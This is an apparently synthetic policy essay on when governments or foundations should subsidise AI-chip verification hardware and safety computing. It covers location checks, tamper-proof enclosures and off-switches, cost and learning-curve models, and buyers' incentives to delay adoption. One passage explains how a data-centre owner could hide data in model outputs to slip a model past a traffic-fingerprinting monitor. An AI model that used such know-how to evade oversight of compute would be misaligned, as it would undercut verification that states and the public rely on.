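# When to subsidise AI verification hardware and safety computing as costs fall

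## What is being subsidised and why the date matters

Verification hardware is equipment that lets an outsider check where AI chips are or what their owners use them for. AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies link together by the thousand to train and run AI models. States need such equipment to enforce export rules, and will need more of it if they ever agree to limit AI development, because no state will hold back unless it can tell whether the others do. Data centre owners have much less reason to buy it, so a government or charitable foundation may pay part of the price, and must then decide when to pay. The same funder may also pay for safety computing, meaning computing time or chips for research on making AI systems safe.

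If the cost of a verification module falls by 20% a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), a funder who can buy 1,000 modules today could buy about 1,560 with the same money in two years. If the chips that these modules would guard all retire five years from now, buying today gives 5,000 module-years of checking and waiting two years gives about 4,700. If the chips retire in six years instead, waiting gives more, about 6,200 module-years compared with 6,000. The better choice therefore depends on the price trend and the life of the chips. It also depends on whether a year of checking soon is worth more than a year of checking later, which this calculation ignores, and on what a "module" is, since the word covers goods at very different stages of readiness.

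### What the money buys

Software is the cheapest option and the furthest along. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by signal delay. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip look further away by slowing the reply. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the owner would have to get the key out of the chip and into a machine close to the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged software of this kind feasible in the near future and fairly cheap.

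Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now offers a tool that infers a chip's location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia presented the software as an optional way to monitor the health of GPU fleets. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by late November 2026, and that Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. This is awkward for the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, which in March had called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia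 staff had privately told him they could do the tracking.

Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* about a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them. Feldgoise still thought delay checks had serious limits and wanted inspections as a supplement.

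Checking what a chip is doing, rather than only where it is, requires hardware, some of which could be added to chips already in use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists several such retrofits: a monitoring processor in a spare slot of the server, a replacement for the network card, and a sealed enclosure around the chip. If the aim is to check past use, the enclosure only needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can open many of them without leaving traces. To back a promise about future use, the enclosure must also disable the chip before an intruder gets at the controls.

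A retrofit can also sit well away from the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for a data centre's connections to the outside world. It computes a short fingerprint of all content that passes through and sends the verifier only the fingerprints. The verifier later picks some of them and demands the matching data, which go to a secure facility for checking. A software simulation of the design ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups have already built traffic-scrubbing devices that run at that higher speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem rather than a scientific one. A harder problem is that an owner could hide information in the AI model's answers. In the worst case, this would let a cluster of 200,000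 GPUs smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A funder who buys such devices early therefore pays more for devices that work less well.

A count of "1,000 modules" means little without knowing how many chips each module covers. At one module per chip, 1,000 would cover 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that part of their device might be repeated once per group of several thousand chips, and at that ratio 1,000 of those parts would cover millions of chips.

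Then there are functions that a manufacturer builds into the chip. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, set out in plain terms. It has two parts:

- A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can read the data and instructions that go in and out. It encrypts and signs what leaves, so that the processors on thousands of chips can trust each other's messages and add up their records.
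- A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to break in, it wipes the secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

Together they let an owner prove a summary claim, for instance that a training run stayed below an agreed number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The owner, a regulator or a group of states can also load rules that the processor enforces, such as one that blocks the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. The design would be open source, so that a rival state could inspect it for hidden controls.

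A flexHEG can be retrofitted or built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne think the built-in version is the most secure, but it needs the manufacturer's help. They estimate that it would take one to four years to get changes into all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that off-chip hardware might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. That looks optimistic, and they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and time of deploying the network version at scale. In June 2026, Cankaya's team was still calling for someone to build a demonstration.

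*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the broadest survey of readiness. It sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers, adapted from the scales engineers use to rate how ready a new technology is. Some mechanisms fall into two tiers because their variants differ in readiness.

| Tier | What puts a mechanism there | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
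| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, with no working prototype | On-chip counting of computation, flexHEG claims, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

The top row consists of records, inspections and legal powers, hardly any of which a funder could buy by the unit. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would most need are in the third row. As of April 2026, nobody had fabricated a flexHEG or tested one against physical attack. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. The rating for software location checks already looks too low, given Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs. The network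 device of Cankaya and colleagues has no entry, but it would belong with the research projects because it has been simulated but not prototyped.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes the emphasis on readiness. It argues that the main limit on hardware-based checks is adoption rather than technical feasibility, since a few chipmakers would have to cooperate before any law required them to. That seems right for location software but premature for flexHEG, because a funder cannot subsidise adoption of something nobody has made, and money spent in 2027 would go to engineers rather than buyers.

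Safety computing raises no such doubts, because researchers rent the same chip-hours as everyone else and the product works today. Unlike verification hardware, a chip-hour is used up in producing part of an experiment.

### Why buyers pay too little

A verification module may help the company that installs it keep track of stock or reassure customers who worry about data security. But it costs money, may slow the chips, and could reveal that the company has broken a rule. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary conditions, and perhaps 5% to satisfy a regulation. Most of the benefit goes to a government that can now sign an agreement, competitors who no longer need to assume the worst, and a public that faces less risk. Harack and colleagues compare the situation without verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain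 from mutual restraint but neither can safely go first. No single data-centre owner collects the value of ending that standoff, so no owner will pay for it.

In a hypothetical example, a module costs $1,000, operator A values it at $300, and the rest of the world gains $1,500 if A installs it. Operator A will not buy the module unsubsidised, although the total benefit of $1,800 exceeds the cost. A subsidy of $700 covers the difference between the price and what the module is worth to A.

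Two other operators, B and C, value the module at $600 and $1,100. If the funder offers everyone $700, all three operators buy, but B needed only $400 and C would have bought without a subsidy. Economists call B and C inframarginal buyers, meaning they would have adopted with a smaller subsidy or with none. The funder spends $2,100 on purchases that needed only $1,100 in subsidy, and could have used the other $1,000 to equip someone else.

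If the cost of a module falls to $500 over a few years, B and C will buy without a subsidy and A will need only $200. Waiting therefore cuts the necessary subsidy from $1,100 to $200, but A and B run unchecked in the meantime. Subsidising B today buys a few years of earlier checking, since B would eventually buy a module anyway. Whether a buyer is inframarginal thus depends on the year as well as on the buyer.

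Rules can make a subsidy redundant, just as falling costs can. Once Nvidia requires an overseas cloud provider to run its location software, a grant to that provider for the same software has no effect. Subsidising location checks might have made sense in 2025, but by the end of 2026 much of the money would go to companies that had to run them anyway.

### Why durable goods raise a question of timing

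A durable good is one that gives service over several years, such as a car, a solar panel or a chip. The purchase date determines how many years of service the buyer gets, and what one year's buyers choose stays in use long afterwards. A chip made in 2027 without a built-in guarantee processor will probably lack one until its owner scraps it, unless someone retrofits it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that if all new chips carry the hardware, the unchecked share of the installed base (all AI chips in use, old and new) will shrink by itself as old chips retire. This is right, but until new chips do carry the hardware, each year's sales add to the stock of chips that nobody can check.

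The start date matters even more for built-in hardware because of its long lead times. Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also argues that governments can impose such hardware only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, a period he expects to end between roughly 2032 and 2036. A two-year delay would move the slow case to the end of 2036, at or past the latest date in that range. The range is uncertain because it depends on guesses about Chinese chipmaking and about training methods that spread the work over many sites. The lead times are firmer, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that technical research therefore cannot wait until a policy needs it.

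Durability also lets buyers wait. A company that expects cheaper or better modules next year can leave its servers as they are until then, and one that has just bought a module won't need another for years. A funder's announcement about next year's subsidy therefore affects purchases this year.

Safety computing bought as chip-hours does not carry over in this way. Nobody can store an hour of 2027 computing for use in 2029, and buying it does not reduce what a laboratory will need later. A funder still has to choose between more research now and more computing later. If the funder buys a laboratory its own chips instead, they do carry over, but they age while prices fall.

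### Who might pay, and what they can borrow from other fields

Governments already fund computing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) names the European Union's AI Factories and a 2024 Japanese programme, neither of which is aimed at safety research. Research agencies fund earlier work, as when Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the flexHEG reports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that development banks or dedicated AI governance funds finance pilots for first adoption in poorer countries. Philanthropic foundations could pay for any of these goods, but unlike governments, they cannot choose to require hardware instead of paying for it.

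Part of a subsidy may end up with the supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* studies a subsidy for each unit of AI that a business uses, where the model's developer can respond by changing its licence fee, which may cancel some of the gain. By inference, the same could happen if a funder subsidised a feature that only one or two chipmakers can build.

Nobody appears to have published a model that sets the date or path of a subsidy for verification hardware. Ansari leaves out economic costs. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that consumers gain more from a subsidy for computing costs than the policy costs only where firms' costs are low enough. A subsidy that isn't worth its cost in one year might therefore be worth it later, as firms' costs fall. But the paper counts what customers gain from AI products, not the benefits of safety or verification.

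The closest tools come from solar power, vehicles and vaccines, but each fits only partly. Solar panels have a long price record, but they give their owners electricity, while a verification module gives its owner very little. Data-centre owners behave more like car buyers, who keep one machine for years and choose when to replace it. A flexHEG chip is most like a vaccine that does not yet exist, because the funder has to encourage its development before there is anything to buy.

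## Finding out which costs are falling, and how fast

The example of the 1,000 modules assumed that a module gets 20% cheaper every year. To replace that guess with evidence, a funder has to know which cost to look up, because "the cost" can mean four different things:

- One-off development cost covers design and testing before the first sale. It stays the same however many units the maker goes on to sell.
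- Unit cost is the cost of making one more module, or of adding the feature to one more chip.
- Performance per dollar is the amount of computing that a dollar spent on AI chips buys.
- Market price is what the buyer actually pays. It includes the seller's profit margin, and a shortage can push it up while production costs stand still.

Of the four measures, only performance per dollar has a good record for AI hardware. Its trend is a reasonable starting point for estimating the other three for safety computing, although chip rents rose in 2026. Using it for verification hardware can be badly misleading.

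### How fast computing gets cheaper

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% interval 36 to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by about 33% a year (26 to 40% across the interval), not 49%, because each year it costs 1/1.49 of what it did the year before.

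Epoch used sales and price data for 24 chips. It defined a chip's performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so that a chip doing many low-precision operations doesn't look better than it is. For each quarter, Epoch added up the performance of all chips sold and divided by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. It then fitted a steady growth rate to the 12 quarterly figures.

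The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to about 79% by the end of 2025. The older H100 got cheaper slowly. Epoch put its price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, which is a gain of about 8% a year in performance per dollar after inflation. Most of the 49% therefore came from switching to a better chip, and a funder who waits gains most by waiting until after a new generation launches. Anyone who projected the 6% trend forward in mid-2024 would have greatly underestimated the improvement, since purchases in 2025 averaged 91% better performance per dollar than those in 2024.

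Three years is a short record, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times more cost-effective, which over nine years is also a gain of about 49% a year. The match may be partly luck, because this compares two top Nvidia chips rather than everything buyers bought.

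The estimate has other weaknesses as a guide for buyers. It uses peak performance from the specification sheet, which real programs often can't reach because of memory or networking limits. It gives most chips a single price for their whole sales run, so it misses later discounts. It also prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including a large margin, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e therefore looks almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, but an outside laboratory renting one would not get that much performance per dollar. The average also depends on who is buying. In the third quarter of 2024, about a tenth of the money went on the H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia sold in China, with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, that quarter's average would have been about 8% higher.

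### Why a cheaper operation does not make a cheaper module

The fall in the cost of computation may be a poor guide to the cost of verification hardware. Between the P100 and the GB300, the cost per operation fell by a factor of 37, but the cost per chip rose by a factor of 5.5. A verification module that guards one chip has a cost per unit, not per operation, and there is no obvious reason for its enclosure, tamper sensors and assembly to get cheaper as computation does.

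Some of the module's parts have to scale with the chip. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If the next chip is twice as fast, the guarantee processor must be twice as fast too. The module may then cost the same as before, because the savings from cheaper computing go into the extra speed.

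The cost of checking computing can fall even if the price per module stays constant. If a module still costs $1,000 but its chip does ten times as much work as its predecessor, the cost of checking a given amount of computing has fallen by 90%. Cost per operation checked is the better measure for a treaty that limits the total computing in a training run, while a budget that must equip 100,000 chips depends on cost per module.

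A module is also easier to accept on a more expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne thought developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra 1–2%, which is $260–520 on a $26,000 H100 alone, and 5% under regulation, or $1,300. They guessed that with high-level support the limit might be 20%, or $5,200. A $1,000 module on an H100 would exceed the ordinary limit but not the regulatory one. On a $60,000 chip, it would be within both.

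### What checking costs, as far as anyone has published

Location checking has the most concrete cost estimate. IAPS put the total at under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That would pay for "landmarks", servers at known places that time the chips' replies. IAPS thought several dozen would be enough to show that a chip is not in a restricted country, and very tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. At those rates, three dozen landmarks would cost $270,000–810,000 over three years, but five dozen over five years would cost $690,000 to $2.1 million, which could exceed the $1 million estimate.

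AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At IAPS's rates, 500 landmarks would cost roughly $6–18 million over five years. The total is higher because the network is more ambitious, but it is still only $6–18 per chip if the network covers a million chips. Adding another chip costs almost nothing, because the chips already have the necessary hardware and need only a firmware update. Since nearly all the cost is fixed, it makes little sense to wait for it to fall. Neither estimate includes the chipmaker's engineering time or the officials needed to follow up suspicious results, and AI Frontiers reports that the US export control agency is badly short of money.

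The published figures for hardware inside the chip measure area rather than dollars. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block stops an essential part of the chip from working unless it has recently received a signed licence, so a thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the rest of the chip. A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

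If the price rose in proportion to the area, this would add about $130 to a $26,000 chip, so a funder would save little by waiting for the silicon to get cheaper. The design work is a bigger burden. Petrie expects that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout and that a flaw in one could stop legitimate use. They would also need the same years of lead time as other built-in hardware.

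Third, verification can reduce performance. The best evidence on this comes from confidential computing, a mode already on sale in which the hardware encrypts data in use and signs a record of the software it has loaded. Petrie and Aarne suggest using it as an early way to verify workloads, but doubt it would stop a sophisticated owner with physical access to the machines.

Measurements of how much confidential computing slows GPUs differ. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two language models on one H100 at fixed request rates and reported gaps in total output of 17.7% and 21.1% between normal and confidential modes. They calculated these percentages relative to the slower, confidential speed. Relative to normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. They advise operators of similar systems to reserve 15–25% extra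 capacity.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the newer B200 lost only 1–3% of its performance in answering users' requests when the software was set up well, but 30–40% with poor settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai and may not be neutral, but they show where the loss comes from. In one test, the processor sent the GPU 181 separate commands for each step of text generation. Encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command, and the step took 2.4 times as long. When they sent all the commands in one package, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

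This cost fell because software improved, with no change to the chip. Later adopters will get the improvement for free, so it's a rapid outside cost decline. The loss in training is harder to fix. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% when training on eight GPUs, all from encrypting the traffic between them. They did not test training across many servers, which is how companies build leading models. On a $26,000 chip, a 10–13% loss wastes about $2,600–3,400 of what the owner paid, more than the price of the $1,000 module in the example. A funder who tracks only the module's price may miss the larger expense. There is no figure for a guarantee processor that handles all of a chip's traffic, and Ansari calls its performance loss an open question in the published literature.

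*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a paper from the US think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives one useful estimate of development cost. It proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to develop a guarantee processor and tamper-proof enclosure. The programme would end with a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then have to turn into a product, so the full development cost would be higher, perhaps much higher. Even so, $30 million is about 0.05% of the $60 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch.

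### The experience curve and the fixed cost

Nobody appears to have published a unit cost for a flexHEG module, so any forecast has to start from an assumed one. The usual tool for projecting it is the experience curve, or Wright's law, named after the engineer who proposed it in 1936:

C = C0(Q/Q0)^-b

Here Q is cumulative output, the total number of units anyone has made so far. C0 is the unit cost when cumulative output was Q0, C is the unit cost at Q, and b measures how quickly cost falls as output grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^-b, so the learning rate, the proportional fall in cost per doubling, is 1 - 2^-b. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

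Suppose the 10,000th module costs $1,000 to make, the learning rate is 20%, and development cost $30 million. Going from 10,000 to 160,000 modules takes four doublings.

| Modules made so far | Cost of making one more | Development cost per module | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| 20,000 | $800 | $1,500 | $2,300 |
| 40,000 | $640 | $750 | $1,390 |
| 80,000 | $512 | $375 | $887 |
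| 160,000 | $410 | $188 | $597 |

The sum falls by about $3,400, of which learning accounts for $590. The rest comes from dividing the same $30 million among more modules, so the sum would fall from $4,000 to about $1,190 even without learning. When a funder sees the average cost of a new product fall steeply, the cause may well be that a fixed cost is being spread over more units.

The difference matters for timing because the development cost per module depends on how many modules people buy, not directly on when they buy them. If everyone waits two years, someone will still have to pay the $30 million, and the first 10,000 modules will still carry $3,000 each. Once someone has paid it, however, it should no longer affect the decision. The next buyer then has to decide whether one more module is worth $1,000, even if the accounts show an average cost of $4,000.

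In this example, the cost of making a module overtakes its share of development cost at about 50,000 units, and learning matters increasingly beyond that volume. The accuracy of the estimated learning rate matters too. After four doublings, a 10% rate gives a unit cost of $656, while a 30% rate gives $240. These figures are for the last module made, and the average is higher. At a 20% rate, the last module costs $410, but a buyer of the 150,000 modules made after the first 10,000 would pay an average of about $546 each.

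To estimate b, an analyst takes the logarithms of cost and cumulative output over several years and fits a straight line, whose slope is -b. This works only if the product stays the same while its cost changes. A module built in 2031 to guard a much faster chip is not the same product as one built in 2028, and an analyst who ignores this will underestimate b. Nobody can estimate b for verification hardware yet, because no modules have been sold. A funder can only borrow a rate from some other product and test how much the decision depends on it.

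### Learning or the passage of time

Suppose that some years from now a maker's records show output doubling and unit cost falling by 20% every year. The records would fit a 20% learning rate, but they would also fit a module that gets 20% cheaper every year however many are bought, because its processors and sensors are getting cheaper for the whole electronics industry. They would fit any mixture of the two as well.

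The mistake can be large. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, outside causes cut the cost at a rate d, and the true learning exponent is b (with both rates in logarithms), cost falls at the rate d + bg each year. The fitted line in effect divides this by g, so it gives an exponent of b + d/g instead of b. If output doubles yearly and outside causes cut the cost by 10% a year, a true learning rate of 11% will look like 20%. Slower output growth makes the error larger because the same outside decline is spread over fewer doublings.

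In a talk on the perils of the learning model, summarised by the National Academies, the economist William Nordhaus made this confusion his main objection. He was criticising energy models, where an inflated learning rate makes early spending on a new technology look better than it is. The same danger applies here. If the 20% fall comes entirely from learning, a funder whose order doubles cumulative output cuts the price of the next module by 20%, and other buyers benefit too. If it comes entirely from outside causes, the order has no effect on the price, and the funder would have paid less by waiting.

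Past forecasting records don't show whether a funder's own purchases will lower the price. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extrapolate cost against cumulative output with forecasts that extrapolate it against time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is to be expected if output usually grows at a fairly steady rate, because the two methods are then nearly equivalent. A funder who only wants to know next year's price can therefore use either method.

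A year when orders stopped, or when a single huge order arrived, would give better evidence of whether production experience is lowering costs. If the cost kept falling at the old pace while the factory stood idle, something else was causing the fall. A maker's cost breakdown would also help. The standard parts of a module (network cards, servers, ordinary processors) will probably get cheaper without any help from a verification programme, while assembling and testing tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips is new work that could get cheaper with practice. If standard parts make up 80% of the cost, a 20% fall in the cost of the remainder with each doubling of cumulative output cuts the total by only 4%.

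Costs can also rise with experience. The National Academies summary cites the Lockheed TriStar airliner and American and French nuclear reactors as examples. Reactors are a worrying precedent for verification hardware because part of the increase came from making them safer. Each time someone defeats a tamper-resistant enclosure, the next version will need stronger protection, so the price may rise even as manufacturing becomes more efficient.

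### How far forecasts miss

The most thorough test of cost forecasts is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each past date, they used only the previous few years of data to project the average rate of change forward, then compared the forecast with what happened. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

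Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's cost equals the previous year's, plus a steady trend, plus a random shock that never wears off. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and t the number of years ahead, the average squared error is

K² × (m - 1)/(m - 3) × (t + t²/m)

The term t accounts for shocks that accumulate over time. The term t²/m accounts for error in the forecaster's estimate of the trend, which matters more with every year of projection. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from few data. Farmer and Lafond observed squared errors about twice as large as this formula gives, because a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. They added a correction for this, and the corrected model fits well.

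Suppose the cost of a $1,000 module behaves like that of solar panels, which fell by about 10% a year with yearly shocks of about 15%. With 33 years of records, as Farmer and Lafond had for solar, the corrected model gives a median forecast of about $610 in five years. There is a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between about $380 and $970, and roughly a one-in-seven chance that it will be higher than today. With only five yearly changes to go on, the chance of a higher cost is more than one in five, and for verification hardware there are no yearly changes to go on.

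Even the record for AI chips is too short for the formula, which needs at least four yearly changes. Epoch's series runs from 2023 to 2025 and contains two. Its 36–66% interval describes how well a growth rate fits those three years and is not a forecast for the next three.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. Transistor costs fell about five times as fast as solar costs, with yearly shocks of 24% instead of 15%. But the faster decline made those shocks much less likely to wipe out the gain from waiting. Safety computing probably behaves like transistors, so a funder can be fairly confident that chips will be more cost-effective in five years, though not of how much more. It is unclear whether a verification module's cost will fall at all. Thirteen of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, showed no reliable fall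 in cost, and Farmer and Lafond excluded them before measuring forecast errors.

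## How expected price falls change when buyers adopt

Cloud companies can read price trends as well as a funder can, so a subsidy that looks large enough may produce no sales if they decide to wait for a lower price. A module will sell slowly while buyers expect its cost to fall, even if the cost is going to stay flat.

### The buyer's rule

Take a company that can buy a module now, in some later year, or never. Its payoff from buying is the module's private value (what the module is worth to the company itself, leaving out the benefits to everyone else), minus the cost, plus any subsidy. The company should buy now only if today's payoff is at least as large as the discounted payoff from the best later date:

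v0 - C0 + s0 ≥ W

W = the largest of B^t × (vt - Ct + st) over all later years t, or zero if none of them is positive

Here v is the private value, C the cost, s the subsidy, and the number after each letter counts years from now. B is the discount factor, today's value of a dollar received in a year. W is the waiting value, the gain the company expects from buying at the best later date, in today's money. It can't be negative because the company can choose never to buy. The smallest subsidy that produces a sale today is therefore C0 - v0 + W.

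Suppose a module costs $2,000, its cost falls by 30% a year, and the seller sells it at cost. The module is worth $1,900 to the company, the discount factor is 0.9, and the company expects no subsidy in later years. These figures are invented, and the private value is set close to the cost so that the effect of waiting stands out.

A short-sighted company, one that ignores the future, compares the $1,900 benefit with the $2,000 price and needs a subsidy of $100 to buy now. Without a subsidy, it would buy after one year, when the price reaches $1,400.

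Now suppose that the company looks ahead and that the module will serve indefinitely, so it is worth $1,900 whenever the company installs it. Waiting one year gives a payoff of 0.9 × ($1,900 - $1,400), or $450. The payoff is $745 for a two-year wait, $885 for three years, $932 for four and $923 for five, so the company would wait four years. To buy now, it would need a subsidy of about $1,032, made up of $100 to cover the current shortfall and $932 to compensate for giving up the later, cheaper purchase. If a funder assumed that buyers were short-sighted and offered only $100, this company would still wait.

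Langer and Lemoine (2018), in *Designing Dynamic Subsidies to Spur Adoption of New Technologies*, wrote the same rule for a buyer who can act at any moment instead of once a year. At the best moment to adopt,

d(v - C + s) = s' - C'

where d is the buyer's yearly discount rate and a prime marks a rate of change per year. The left side is the cost of waiting a little longer: the buyer postpones the whole net payoff and loses the interest on it. The right side is the gain from waiting, which is the rise in the subsidy plus the fall in the cost. (C' is negative when the cost is falling, so subtracting it adds to the gain.) The buyer waits while the right side is larger and adopts when the two are equal.

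In the example, d is about 10.5%, the continuous equivalent of a discount factor of 0.9. One year from now the payoff would be $500, so postponing it would cost about $53 a year, while the price would still be falling by about $500 a year. The cost of waiting and the yearly price fall become equal after about 4.3 years, when the module costs $433 and both are about $155 a year. A perfectly patient buyer, with d near zero, would wait until the net cost stopped falling, while an extremely impatient one would buy as soon as the payoff turned positive, as the short-sighted company does.

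### Retrofits have something to wait for

Few modules will serve indefinitely. If the module is a retrofit on a chip with five years of service left, each year of waiting loses a year of use. Spreading the same $1,900 evenly over those five years, with the same discounting, makes each year of service worth about $464, compared with $190 a year for a module that serves indefinitely.

Waiting another year saves the company this year's cost minus 0.9 times next year's. The company should wait if that saving exceeds the value of the year's service it gives up.

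| Years from now | Cost of a module | Saving from waiting one more year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $2,000 | $740 |
| 1 | $1,400 | $518 |
| 2 | $980 | $363 |
| 3 | $686 | $254 |
| 4 | $480 | $178 |

With $464 at stake each year, the company waits two years and then buys. By then the module costs $980 and its three remaining years of service are worth $1,257. The payoff is $277, or $225 in today's money, so the company needs a subsidy of about $325 to buy now. With only $190 at stake each year, it still waits until the fourth year, as before.

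If the part can only be installed at the factory and the company needs the chip now, it cannot benefit from next year's lower price because it cannot add the part later. The value of waiting is zero, so a $100 subsidy is enough. Expected price falls therefore matter most for retrofits. The subsidy needed for the same part could be $1,032, $325 or $100, depending only on how long the part will be used and whether the buyer can add it later.

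When the security component is built into the chip, a company that can postpone buying the chip still gains by waiting, mainly because chips are improving rapidly and much less because the component will get cheaper. But companies racing to expand their data centres seem unlikely to delay a chip order until next year to save on a security component.

A chipmaker has more room to wait. It can leave the guarantee processor out of this generation and put it in the next one, so paying for built-in parts may shift the delay from the data centre to the chipmaker. The rule above would apply to the chipmaker too, with the cost of redesigning a chip in place of the price of a module, but nobody has published the numbers needed to use it.

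For retrofits, the value of waiting shrinks quickly as chips age. On a chip with four years left, the same module would be worth about $1,596 against today's price of $2,000, and buying it in a later year would not pay either. The company needs a subsidy of $404 now, none of it to compensate for waiting. On a chip with three years left, it needs $743. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the lead time for adding secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures to existing chips at one to three years, so many of the chips that companies are installing today will be well into their working lives before anyone can sell a module for them. By then, owners will be deciding whether to buy a module at all, and the prospect of a cheaper one next year will hardly affect that decision.

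A device on a data centre's outside connections, like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed, might outlast several generations of chips. Its buyers would be closer to the indefinite case and could wait years to buy. Owners who cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips may be in a similar position, since they have reason to keep their old ones longer.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

In the five-year case, the subsidy the company needs drops from $325 to about $207 if the module's cost falls by 25% a year instead of 30%. At 20% a year it drops to $100, because the chip ages faster than the module gets cheaper and no later purchase would be worthwhile. So a funder who expects module costs to fall slowly has little reason to worry about waiting, provided that buyers expect the same.

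The effect of expected price falls also depends on how much the buyer values the module. Operator A, in the first section, valued a module at $300. If that value also covers five years of service, A will never buy at these prices, since the module still costs $480 after four years. A therefore gains nothing by waiting, and the subsidy it needs is $1,700, the gap between cost and value. Waiting is mainly a problem with buyers who are nearly willing to pay for the module themselves. If Petrie and Aarne are right about how little extra cost developers will tolerate, many data-centre owners will be more like A than like the company in the example.

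Uncertainty, by contrast, makes waiting more valuable. Suppose next year's cost is equally likely to be $700 or $2,100, still averaging $1,400. The five-year company can wait and buy only if the price turns out low. Half the time it gains $896 and otherwise it loses nothing, so waiting is worth at least $403 in today's money instead of $225. The company therefore needs a subsidy of at least $503 to buy now. The forecasting errors that Farmer and Lafond measured give buyers a further reason to wait, even when the average forecast is the same.

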